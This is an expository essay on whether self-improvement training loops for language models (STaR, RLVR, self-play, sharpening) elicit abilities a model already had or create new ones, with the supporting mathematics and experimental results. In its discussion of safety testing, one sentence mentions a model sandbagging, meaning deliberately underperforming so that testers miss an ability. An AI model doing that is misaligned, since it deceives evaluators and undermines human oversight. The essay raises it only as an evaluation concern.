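# Whether self-improvement loops elicit existing knowledge or create new competence

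## Self-improvement loops and the question they raise

In a self-improvement loop, an AI model produces outputs, something selects or scores those outputs, and developers train the model on the result. Much of the improvement in large language models' mathematics and programming now comes from such loops. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation and in which each round builds on the one before. This definition allows a teacher model or an automatic verifier to take part, as long as the loop runs unattended.

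When a model scores higher after this kind of training, the gain may be elicitation, meaning the model now does reliably what it could already do some of the time, or creation, meaning it now does something it could not do before. The score alone does not distinguish the two, and understanding why requires knowing what a language model is.

### Language models as distributions over answers

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer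 text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a question works as a prompt because answers often follow questions in the text used to train models.

The probabilities multiply. If "all" has probability .44, and "the" then has probability .77 after it, the continuation "all the" has probability of about .34. For a question *x* and a complete answer *y* made of words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

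A network that predicts the next word also assigns a probability, usually a tiny one, to every possible complete answer. Whether a model can solve a problem is therefore a matter of degree. One model may reach the right answer in nine samples out of ten and another in one out of ten thousand, so researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

Temperature is a setting that changes how adventurous the sampling is. The network's raw output is a score *u* for each word, and the program divides every score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

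$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

In the four-word example, the top word has its original probability of .44 at temperature τ = 1, .59 at τ = 0.5, and .95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Changing the temperature teaches the network nothing, but a model whose most probable answer is usually right will score better at a low temperature than at a high one. Some of the gains from self-improvement loops look much like this effect.

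### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct word more probable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the parameters in the same way, using a much smaller collection of questions and instructions paired with good responses.

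In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the version that made chatbots pleasant to use, the score came from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Lambert notes that much of this preference feedback, originally from people, now comes from AI models.

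Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers from an outside source, whereas reinforcement learning can reward an answer only after the model has sampled it. This suggests that reinforcement learning might only make answers the model could already produce more frequent, but it does not prove it, because training on problems the model solves can change what it samples on problems it doesn't.

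### One round of a loop

Every self-improvement loop produces outputs, selects or scores them, trains the model on the results, and repeats. For reasoning in language models, the historical starting point is the Self-Taught Reasoner. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented it as, to their knowledge, the first technique that let a pretrained language model use its own language ability to improve itself over repeated rounds. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One of their tasks was CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with 9,741 training questions, five options for each, and an answer key.

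In each round, the program places ten worked examples before every question. Each example gives a short rationale and then the answer. GPT-J follows the same format, writing a rationale for the new question and then picking an option. The program keeps the rationale only if that option matches the answer key.

GPT-J gets a second try at the questions it answered wrong, this time with the right answer marked. In the worked example about where grapes go just before checkout, the word CORRECT appears next to "grocery cart", so the model only has to supply reasons. If the second try ends on the right option, the program removes the hint and stores the rationale as if GPT-J had produced it unaided. The researchers then fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, and the retrained model writes the rationales for the next round. They start from the original model each time to avoid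 overfitting.

With the ten examples alone, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the test questions correctly. After STaR it answered 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. But GPT-J also reached 60.0% when the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers alone, so much of the improvement was possible without self-written reasoning. The filter also let bad rationales into the training data when they happened to end in the right answer, and with five options a guess is right a fifth of the time.

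The results on addition are more striking. Even with worked examples, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A single round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds, accuracy across sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. Without hints, the model improved in steps, generally remaining poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

Did GPT-J learn to add, or did it already have the ability in some form? These figures cannot settle it. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at low temperature, which reveals a model's favourite answer and little about what lies beneath it, and the hints fed correct answers in from outside. What is clear is that a loop needs something to start from. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, never got going, even in arithmetic. The mathematics shows why. STaR approximates a form of reinforcement learning in which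 a question *x* with known answer *a* shifts the model's parameters in the direction

$$g(x) = \sum_{r} p(r, a \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(r, a \mid x)$$

Here *r* runs over all possible rationales, *p*(*r*, *a* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes rationale *r* and then the correct answer, and the term with ∇ is the change in the parameters that would make this output more probable. Only rationales that end in the correct answer appear in the sum, and each counts in proportion to how often the model produces it. A failed attempt therefore contributes nothing, and neither does a problem on which every attempt fails, a limitation that the hints were used to get around.

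### Who or what does the selecting

STaR is an example of self-training on filtered answers. This method keeps only the model outputs that match a known answer or pass some other outside test, and uses them as ordinary fine-tuning data.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same outside check but makes fuller use of the results. A checker (a set of unit tests, a known answer, or a proof assistant) scores every rollout, or complete answer the model samples. The common algorithms then make successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely. The name comes from the Tülu 3 project of 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made the method popular in 2025. According to Lambert, developers now use far more compute at every stage of post-training, and a growing share goes to RLVR.

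In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher copy usually works under better conditions. For example, it may be given privileged context, such as a worked solution, while the student copy is given only the question. Training then pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's. The extra material shapes the target, often without a separate step to sort good outputs from bad, so whoever supplied that material has in effect done the selecting. STaR used a related technique earlier, in which the program shows the model a hint and then deletes it.

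Self-critique and self-reward methods replace the external evaluator with a score based on the model's own confidence, the agreement among its samples, or its own written evaluation. Zelikman and colleagues already suggested one such scheme in passing, in which STaR could run on questions without an answer key by treating the majority answer among many samples as correct. The obvious danger is that the majority answer may be wrong.

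Self-play pits a model against copies of itself. In a board game, the rules alone determine the winner. In versions for language models, one copy typically writes problems and another solves them. Selection then depends on whatever can check the solutions, which may be a program or only the model's own vote.

### Two clear cases and the ground between them

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a reward that required the right number inside an answer tag or box. On a word problem about DVDs, the starting model reached the correct answer, 7, but left out the tag, so the strict grader marked it wrong. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and put the 7 where the grader would read it. In one run, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose by 23 percentage points when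 the grader required the tag, but by only 5 when it accepted the number in any format. Most of that gain came from presentation, which makes it a clear case of elicitation. Formatting does not explain all of the model's improvement, however, since 2,000 further training steps raised the format-blind score from 0.300 to 0.408.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is at the other end, because its training created new competence. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a neural network that began with no knowledge of the game and played at random. The program combined the network with a search algorithm and played against itself, and the developers' algorithm tuned the network to predict the moves and the eventual winner. The search then used the stronger network in the next batch of games. After three days the program beat the version that had defeated the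 champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it had overtaken the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player. Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to other games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) specifies that the outside input was the rules. Sampling more moves from the starting network could not have produced such play on any affordable budget.

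Most results with language models fall between the two. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet before its first loop, so it never starts from random play. When it shows a new behaviour afterwards, it is usually unclear whether the starting model lacked that behaviour, produced it rarely, or had been pretrained on examples of it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) treats this difficulty as central to the dispute.

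Small artificial tasks make the middle ground easier to see. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities depends on the state of the starting model. Qu trained small language models to perform two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit while dropping any carry. The test problems required chains of two to four operations. One version of Qwen3-1.7B performed each operation perfectly by itself but solved none of 150 chained problems in 64 attempts at each, and it still solved none after reinforcement learning.

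Qu then gave that version 100 worked chains before the reinforcement learning. This time, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 6.4% to 45.2%, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 18.0% to 48.2%. The second increase means that the training made new problems solvable as well as making occasional successes more common, although the model already had all the ingredients. With 300 worked chains, the model started at 75.1% on a single attempt and 89.3% within 64, and reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable. These are toy problems and very small models, but the same algorithm had no effect, made new problems solvable, or mostly improved reliability, depending on where the model started.

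*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) places such cases on a scale, from making likely answers more consistent, to amplifying rare ones, to discoveries that require a change in how the model generates its attempts, and finally to tasks that require new information, tools or ways of learning. On this view, whether reinforcement learning creates new capability depends on whether the reward is combined with something that extends what the model can reach, as search did in AlphaGo Zero.

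Whether loops create new competence or only elicit existing knowledge matters for forecasting, because if they only elicit it, the starting model sets a limit that more practice can't raise. Lambert long held roughly that view of post-training, but now considers it an open question whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. The distinction also matters for safety tests. If a little training can bring out an ability, the model already had it when testers missed it, either because they prompted the model poorly or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

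To judge a particular gain, an evaluator first defines what the starting model "could already do" under a stated budget of attempts, prompting and search, because a score of zero means little without knowing how many attempts the model had. The evaluator then lists everything that enters the loop from outside, which for STaR would include the answer key and the hints. It is worth measuring the starting model under that budget, and checking what training changed in the model's outputs and inside the network, only after these two steps. Finally, the evaluator tests the trained model on tasks that the starting model cannot do.

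## Defining elicited and created ability

Language models give every finite answer some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025). Even an untrained network gives a tiny positive probability to a correct proof that the square root of two is irrational. The simplest definition of a created ability is that the starting model could not produce the right answer and the trained model can. If "could not" means "had probability zero", this definition never applies to a language model.

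Some sampling settings reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero. A common one samples at each step only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and discards the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token becomes impossible, but turning the setting off makes it possible again without the network learning anything.

A usable definition of ability has to specify how likely success must be, and under what conditions. It isn't enough that a model could possibly produce the right output. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. By luck, it could match any answer a language model gives, but nobody would conclude that it can do arithmetic.

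### Accessible support

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* replaces strict possibility with accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice under a finite budget. Training that makes behaviours inside this set more reliable is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. The budget covers sampling, decoding, search and optimisation. Including optimisation is awkward because, with a large enough allowance for further training, the trained model's behaviours would count as accessible from the start. For judging a self-improvement loop, it is safer to include only attempts, prompting and search in the budget.

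The paper pictures a model's possible answers as a landscape and describes four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The behaviour already lies in a basin, meaning that the model produces it under ordinary sampling. Training steadies it, as with a preferred format or tone, and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do much the same job.
- **Tail reweighting.** The behaviour is rare in single attempts but turns up in many. Making it common can raise a benchmark score sharply, which is easy to mistake for creation.
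- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Success depends on a run of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or a series of tool calls. Something has to preserve partial progress, such as a search that stores promising beginnings or a checker that rewards good steps.
- **Unsupported.** Neither the demonstrations nor the model's samples ever reach the behaviour, so fine-tuning has nothing to copy and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

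The boundary between a tail and a barrier is not sharp, because an answer that requires five unlikely steps is also an answer with a low probability. The practical difference is how many attempts search can save. If each of five steps succeeds once in a hundred tries, plain sampling completes the chain once in ten billion attempts. With a checker for every step, search takes about a hundred tries per step, or five hundred in all.

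Wu and colleagues define accessibility in a way that researchers can measure. Let *s*(*x*) be the chance that one sampled answer to question *x* passes the checker, under a stated sampling method. The question is accessible if *s*(*x*) exceeds a chosen threshold ε. The result can change with the number of attempts allowed. On a hard graph-colouring task, one starting model was right 12% of the time on a single attempt, and the model trained from it by reinforcement learning was right 96% of the time. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both models solved every problem. The training would therefore appear to create a large new ability if an evaluator allowed one attempt, but none if the evaluator allowed 2,048.

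### What a reward does to the probabilities

Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers and charge a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a given question, let *p*₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of answer *y*, *q*(*y*) the new probability, and *R*(*y*) the reward. The ideal result of training is the distribution *q* that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

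The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q* has moved from *p*₀, and β sets the price of moving. The new probabilities must add up to one, a condition that enters the calculation through an extra constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to *q*(*y*) to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0$$

and solving for *q*(*y*) gives

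$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the total equal one. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. It follows that a rarer answer *a* overtakes a more common answer *b* when

$$\beta < \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\log\left(p_0(b)/p_0(a)\right)}$$

Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01 and earns a reward of 1, while the model's most likely wrong answer starts at 0.5 and earns nothing. The wrong answer is then 50 times as likely as the right one. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9, so the right answer becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below 1/3.9, or about 0.26. If all the other answers are also wrong, the right one has a probability of 22% at β = 0.3 and 60% at β = 0.2. Such a jump in score can look like a discovery, but the formula only multiplies a probability the model already gave to the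 right answer.

If the right answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, the same calculation puts the crossing point at a β of about 0.05. That is a seemingly modest change of setting, but a million rollouts would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the answer even once. The formula describes the best distribution when every possible answer has been scored, whereas a real loop scores only the answers it samples.

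Reweighting can also change which answers are accessible. Wu and colleagues show that, with a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, and can raise the chance of answering correctly above any fixed threshold below certainty. Suppose the starting model gives an answer a probability of one in ten thousand, and the budget is a hundred attempts. The model would find the answer about 1% of the time, so the answer is out of reach. If a long training run happens to sample and reinforce it, the trained model may produce it in about half of its attempts. Under that budget this is creation, even though the mechanism was reweighting. Elicitation and creation describe changes in which answers a model can reach, so a claim about the mechanism needs separate evidence.

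The formula also treats each question separately, so it leaves out how practice on some problems changes the model's answers to others. How much this practice helps with a problem the loop has never solved may depend on which parts of the solution the model already has.

### Whole solutions and component skills

Qu proposes two measurements of the starting model. Full-solution support is how often the model reaches a complete correct solution within the largest practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each component skill when the prompt names the operation and supplies the intermediate result, so the model has nothing to plan.

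A model that scores high on both is in the amplification state. Reinforcement learning should then improve its success on the first attempt a lot, but its success over many attempts only a little. A model that has the components but produces few or no whole solutions is composition-limited. It may learn from rewards to combine the components if a correct combination turns up during training; otherwise it needs worked examples, easier problems first, or credit for intermediate steps. A model that scores low on both is acquisition-limited, and probably needs teaching before practice. If a model produces whole solutions but fails the component tests, Qu suspects the measurement is wrong, because the model may have memorised answers or found a route the tester did not consider.

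The protocol runs before any reinforcement learning. The evaluator obtains reference solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, checks them, and breaks them into ordered steps. The evaluator then samples many complete answers from the starting model and checks the reasoning in some of the correct ones, since a guess can also be right. The component score for a problem is the success rate on its weakest step, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution fail. The evaluator also measures a handoff curve by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and recording how often it finishes the problem. If a little help raises success greatly, the model probably struggles with planning or chaining steps together. Qu also asks evaluators to fix the thresholds between states in advance and to report how varying them changes the results.

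To test the scheme, Qu used the digit-string problems from Yuan and colleagues' work on composing skills, in which a model must chain a rotation and an increment. Qu first trained some versions of each model on both operations separately. The other versions were trained separately only on rotation, and saw the increment only in worked chains or not at all. Qu then trained every version with 150 updates of reinforcement learning, repeated with three random seeds, and rewarded an answer only when every step was correct. The table gives the percentage of 150 unseen problems that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

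| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 worked chains | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 worked chains | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 worked chains | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
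| Both operations, then 300 worked chains | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

Full-solution support predicts these results well. All nine versions that solved something beforehand improved, and eight of the nine that solved nothing still solved nothing afterward. The exception is Gemma with both operations, which went from solving none of the problems to solving half. Qu found in the training logs that this version had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of the six just once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the unseen problems would produce less than one success on average, so the zero in the table is unsurprising. Very few successes were enough to start the improvement, at a rate too low for a test set of this size to detect reliably.

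Primitive coverage predicts improvement less well. Near-perfect scores on both operations did not help either Qwen model until it had seen worked chains. The versions with rotation practice and 300 worked chains scored at most 1% on the increment in isolation, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved substantially. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that the component score predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. The models are also small, and the problems have a known list of parts, which is rare in ordinary mathematics.

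### Knowledge, competence and performance

Qu's results show how the same training can both elicit existing knowledge and create new competence. Qwen3-1.7B could already perform the two operations, and training taught it to chain them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RLVR may produce a new capability without adding knowledge, by making long combinations reliable.

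An older distinction, from linguistics and cognitive science, separates competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone manages on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. The poor light affects his performance but not his competence. Similarly, the prompt and the sampling method can affect a language model's performance without changing its competence. The model that did its arithmetic correctly but omitted the answer tag had a performance problem.

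A correct answer can also mislead. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "tries" to mean only that the best explanation of the output is that the model was aiming at the task. One test is to change the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "plus" replaces "+".

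On this account, fine-tuning produces a different model, so its success does not directly prove that the earlier model had the ability. But if very little training was enough, that is indirect evidence that it did. Training can also change how often a model tries to do something without changing how well it does when it tries. Harding and Sharadin think this is mostly what happens when developers train a model not to produce hate speech.

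Their account has a problem if such training works so well that no prompt could ever make the model attempt hate speech again. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible fix, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success, and to measure availability by the probability of the outputs that carry out the action. The answer then depends again on how small a probability is too small.

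### Drawing the line by prompting or by information

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (altering the network's internal activity while it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This test is easy to apply, but the result depends on how hard someone looked for a prompt. It also classes a behaviour that appears once in a hundred attempts as absent if no prompt makes it consistent, even though a hundred attempts would probably produce it.

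Another approach measures how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the observation that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training. Their measure adds up, over *n* training examples, how much worse the model predicted each label just before learning from it than the finished model predicts new ones:

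$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right]$$

Here ℓᵢ is the prediction error on example *i*, in bits, and *L*_final is the finished model's average error on unseen examples. Two models might both begin at 2 bits per label and end at 0.5. If one reaches its final level after four examples, it has absorbed 6 bits, which looks like elicitation. If the other improves steadily over a hundred examples, it has absorbed about 75 bits, which looks like teaching.

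A single example can be enough for elicitation because the model may only need to be shown which of its existing skills to use. The reply to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows which is wanted. Learning an answer format also causes an early burst of improvement, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. The examples in their paper are simplified mathematical models, and the result depends on the training algorithm. They also define the measure for labelled examples, so it does not transfer directly to a loop that learns only from rewards.

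### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic can object that these definitions only label points on a continuous scale. Every answer starts with some probability and training raises it, so the line between elicitation and creation is arbitrary.

Problems with several steps illustrate the objection. If a model gets each of five independent steps right with probability 0.3, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If the probability for each step rises to 0.7, the probability of completing all five rises to about 0.168. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as an amplifier at the level of the steps and a creator at the level of the problem, so the same improvement fits both descriptions.

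Wang and colleagues classify problems by how often a model solves them. A problem is beyond the model if 128 attempts produce no success, which means the success rate is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. It is feasible if the success rate is at least 12.5%, or an average of one success in eight attempts. Problems between these thresholds belong to neither class, so a small fluctuation cannot move a problem from one class to the other. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems that had been beyond the starting models, 22.6% became feasible, with an average success rate of about 0.60.

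This is good evidence that practice on parts can make whole problems solvable, but Wang and colleagues base their definition on "exhaustive sampling", and 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A problem with a 0.0024 probability of success per attempt has a 27% chance of being solved within 128 attempts and a 91% chance within 1,000. The same training could therefore count as creation if the test allows 128 attempts and as elicitation if it allows 1,000.

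The scale is continuous, as the sceptic says, but whether an ability counts as elicited or created has a definite answer once the evaluator sets the number of attempts allowed. That number can follow from the purpose of the evaluation. To predict whether reinforcement learning can get started, the relevant number is how many rollouts the loop will draw. To estimate what users gain, it is how many answers they can check, and checking a thousand programs with automatic tests takes much less effort than checking a thousand essays. For a dangerous ability, a single success may matter. The exact cutoff is unimportant if the verdict is the same at ten attempts and at ten thousand, but if the verdict changes, the evaluator should report where.

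Even with a fixed budget, one sound success shows that the model can reach an answer, but a run of failures only sets an upper limit on its success rate. After *n* failures, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, the success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million would take about three million failed attempts.

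### How to word a claim

A well-made claim gives the conditions and keeps them the same before and after training. It also counts losses, since a trained model may fail on problems that the starting model solved. One general form is:

> With this prompt, these sampling settings and this checker, the starting model solved *a* of *N* problems within *k* attempts each. After training with these outside inputs, the model solved *b* under the same conditions, including *c* that the starting model had not solved. It no longer solved *d* problems that the starting model had solved. If ability means solving a problem within *k* attempts, the training created the ability to solve those *c* problems.

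For one of Qu's results, the claim would read: "After practice on both operations and 100 worked chains, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18.0% of 150 unseen problems within 64 attempts each. After reinforcement learning with a program that checked every step, it solved 48.2%, averaged over three runs. Judged by what the model could solve within 64 attempts, reinforcement learning created the ability to solve at least another 30% of the problems, using operations the model could already perform."

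## Tracing what the loop adds from outside

Few self-improvement loops are fully self-contained. If a trained model can do something the starting model could not, the new ability came either from useful outside input or from the loop's own computation. To tell which, an evaluator needs a full list of the outside inputs.

| Where to look | What it can supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problems | Which skills the model practises, and at what difficulty | The CommonsenseQA questions in STaR |
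| Prompts and worked examples | A method and an answer format | STaR's ten worked rationales |
| Checker | Whether each answer is right | An answer key, unit tests, a proof assistant |
| Privileged context | Part or all of a solution | STaR's hints |
| Stronger teacher | Answers or grades from a more capable model | A large model marking a small model's essays |
| Environment | The consequences of an action | The rules of Go, a compiler's error message |
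| Human filtering | Judgements about which outputs or training runs to keep | Developers keeping the best of ten runs |

Some of these inputs do not appear in the training data. Developers who drop the questions their model always fails, or who save whichever version scores best on a labelled test, have used the answers even if the model was never trained on them. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) treats a verifier's ruling, a retrieved document and an expert's note as the same kind of input, and human supervision as another source of information that differs mainly in cost.

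It can be hard to tell whether a judge is outside the loop. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, call a signal external if it influences which outputs are kept and the model's current outputs do not fully determine it. By this definition, a frozen judge is external, but a judge that trains along with the model is not. When they repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts, it accepted fewer answers each round and ended up rejecting nearly everything, even though the answers it assessed stayed the same.

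Freezing the judge prevents this drift, but the judge may still add knowledge from outside, depending on which model was frozen. A copy of the starting model contains nothing that the starting model lacked, so any gain it produces came from inside. A stronger model acts as a teacher and can pass on knowledge that the starting model didn't have.

A model can also learn something from an outside signal that the signal's designers did not intend. In another of Li and colleagues' projects, all the correct solutions came from a model family that writes at length and all the incorrect ones from a family that writes tersely. They trained a judge on these solutions, and it learned to recognise length and style. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy at judging mathematics stalled.

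### Why a closed loop cannot add information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that no processing of data can increase the information the data carry about their source. Li and colleagues apply it to a loop with no outside signal. Let *X* be the task, *Z*ₜ the model after *t* rounds, and *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) the mutual information between them, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the task. The next model learns only from the current model's outputs, so

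$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

Random sampling doesn't change this, because random numbers carry no information about the task. An outside signal *S* does change it:

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The extra term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what the model already contains. It is zero for a checker that accepts everything.

Li and colleagues conclude that we should expect closed loops to collapse, since sampling and training errors lose a little information in every round. That conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports, because accuracy can rise while information stays the same or falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises from 40% to 100% with no information from outside.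 Anyone could have found the same answer by sampling the starting model enough times and picking the most common answer. If the most common answer had been wrong, the same training would have reduced accuracy to zero.

Experiments show both stagnation and temporary gains. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a closed loop that tried to recover a hidden rule barely improved, although it stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence it had generated and accepted. Two loops with an independent verifier beat its accuracy by about 45 percentage points. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a self-play loop that treats the majority answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test questions rose to a peak at round 4, which needs explaining, and was falling by round 9.

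### Sharpening and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a closed loop cannot create information. They argue that the loop's gains are computational, because a model can recognise good answers that it seldom produces.

A program can easily compute the probability of a complete answer, but finding the most probable answer is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Five equally likely endings follow A, so each complete answer starting with A has probability 0.12. One ending follows B with probability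 0.9, so that answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer a third as likely as the best one.

The theory replaces an outside checker with a self-reward, usually the log-probability the model assigns to an answer. Sharpening means moving the model towards answers with a high self-reward, and Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this.

SFT-Sharpening samples *N* answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes the model on the answers it kept. RLHF-Sharpening uses the self-reward as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Putting *R*(*y*) = log *p*₀(*y*) into the reweighting formula from the previous section gives

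$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The right answer that started at 40%, against three wrong ones at 20% each, rises to 57%, or to 91% at β = 0.25. This is like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single words.

A loop can only reinforce the best answer if it finds it. Let *y*\*(*x*) be the answer to question *x* with the highest self-reward. Huang and colleagues measure the starting model's coverage by

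$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If every best answer has a probability of one in a hundred, the coefficient is 100, which is also the average number of samples needed to see one. A few rare answers can dominate the coefficient. If the best answers to nine questions each have probability one half and the best answer to a tenth has probability one in a million, the coefficient is about 100,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that works only by sampling answers and looking up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. SFT-Sharpening comes close to that minimum.

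Exploration can remove the need for the coverage condition. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF-Sharpening that gives the learner a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. The bonus helps when answers share structure, so that the learner can infer something about the scores of many answers from the scores of a few. In a simple family of models where *d* numbers determine every score, the number of samples required grows as a power of *d*, whereas SFT-Sharpening can need exponentially many. The proof also assumes that the best answer scores clearly higher than the second best, and Huang and colleagues call the example stylised.

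This result separates the question of whether a loop has created an ability from the question of whether its answer is correct. Exploration might find an answer that no practical amount of plain sampling would reach. If the stated budget covers only plain sampling, the loop has then created an ability, even though nothing came in from outside. But the answer it finds is still the one the starting model rates highest, and that answer may be wrong.

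### The best-of-50 tests

Huang and colleagues tested whether the answers a model rates most probable are good ones, using seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. For up to 256 questions per set, they sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This beat a single sample for every combination of model and task. The results against greedy decoding, a stronger baseline, were mixed, but the method improved every model on at least one task and at least one model on every task. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

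Llama3.2-3B-Instruct sometimes got worse with more samples because its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. GPT-3.5 got worse on grade-school mathematics because short answers, which left out the reasoning, tend to have higher probabilities. Dividing each answer's score by its length, or taking a majority vote, generally worked better.

At least one of the 50 answers was correct for almost every question, which suggests that better selection could achieve much more. But on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

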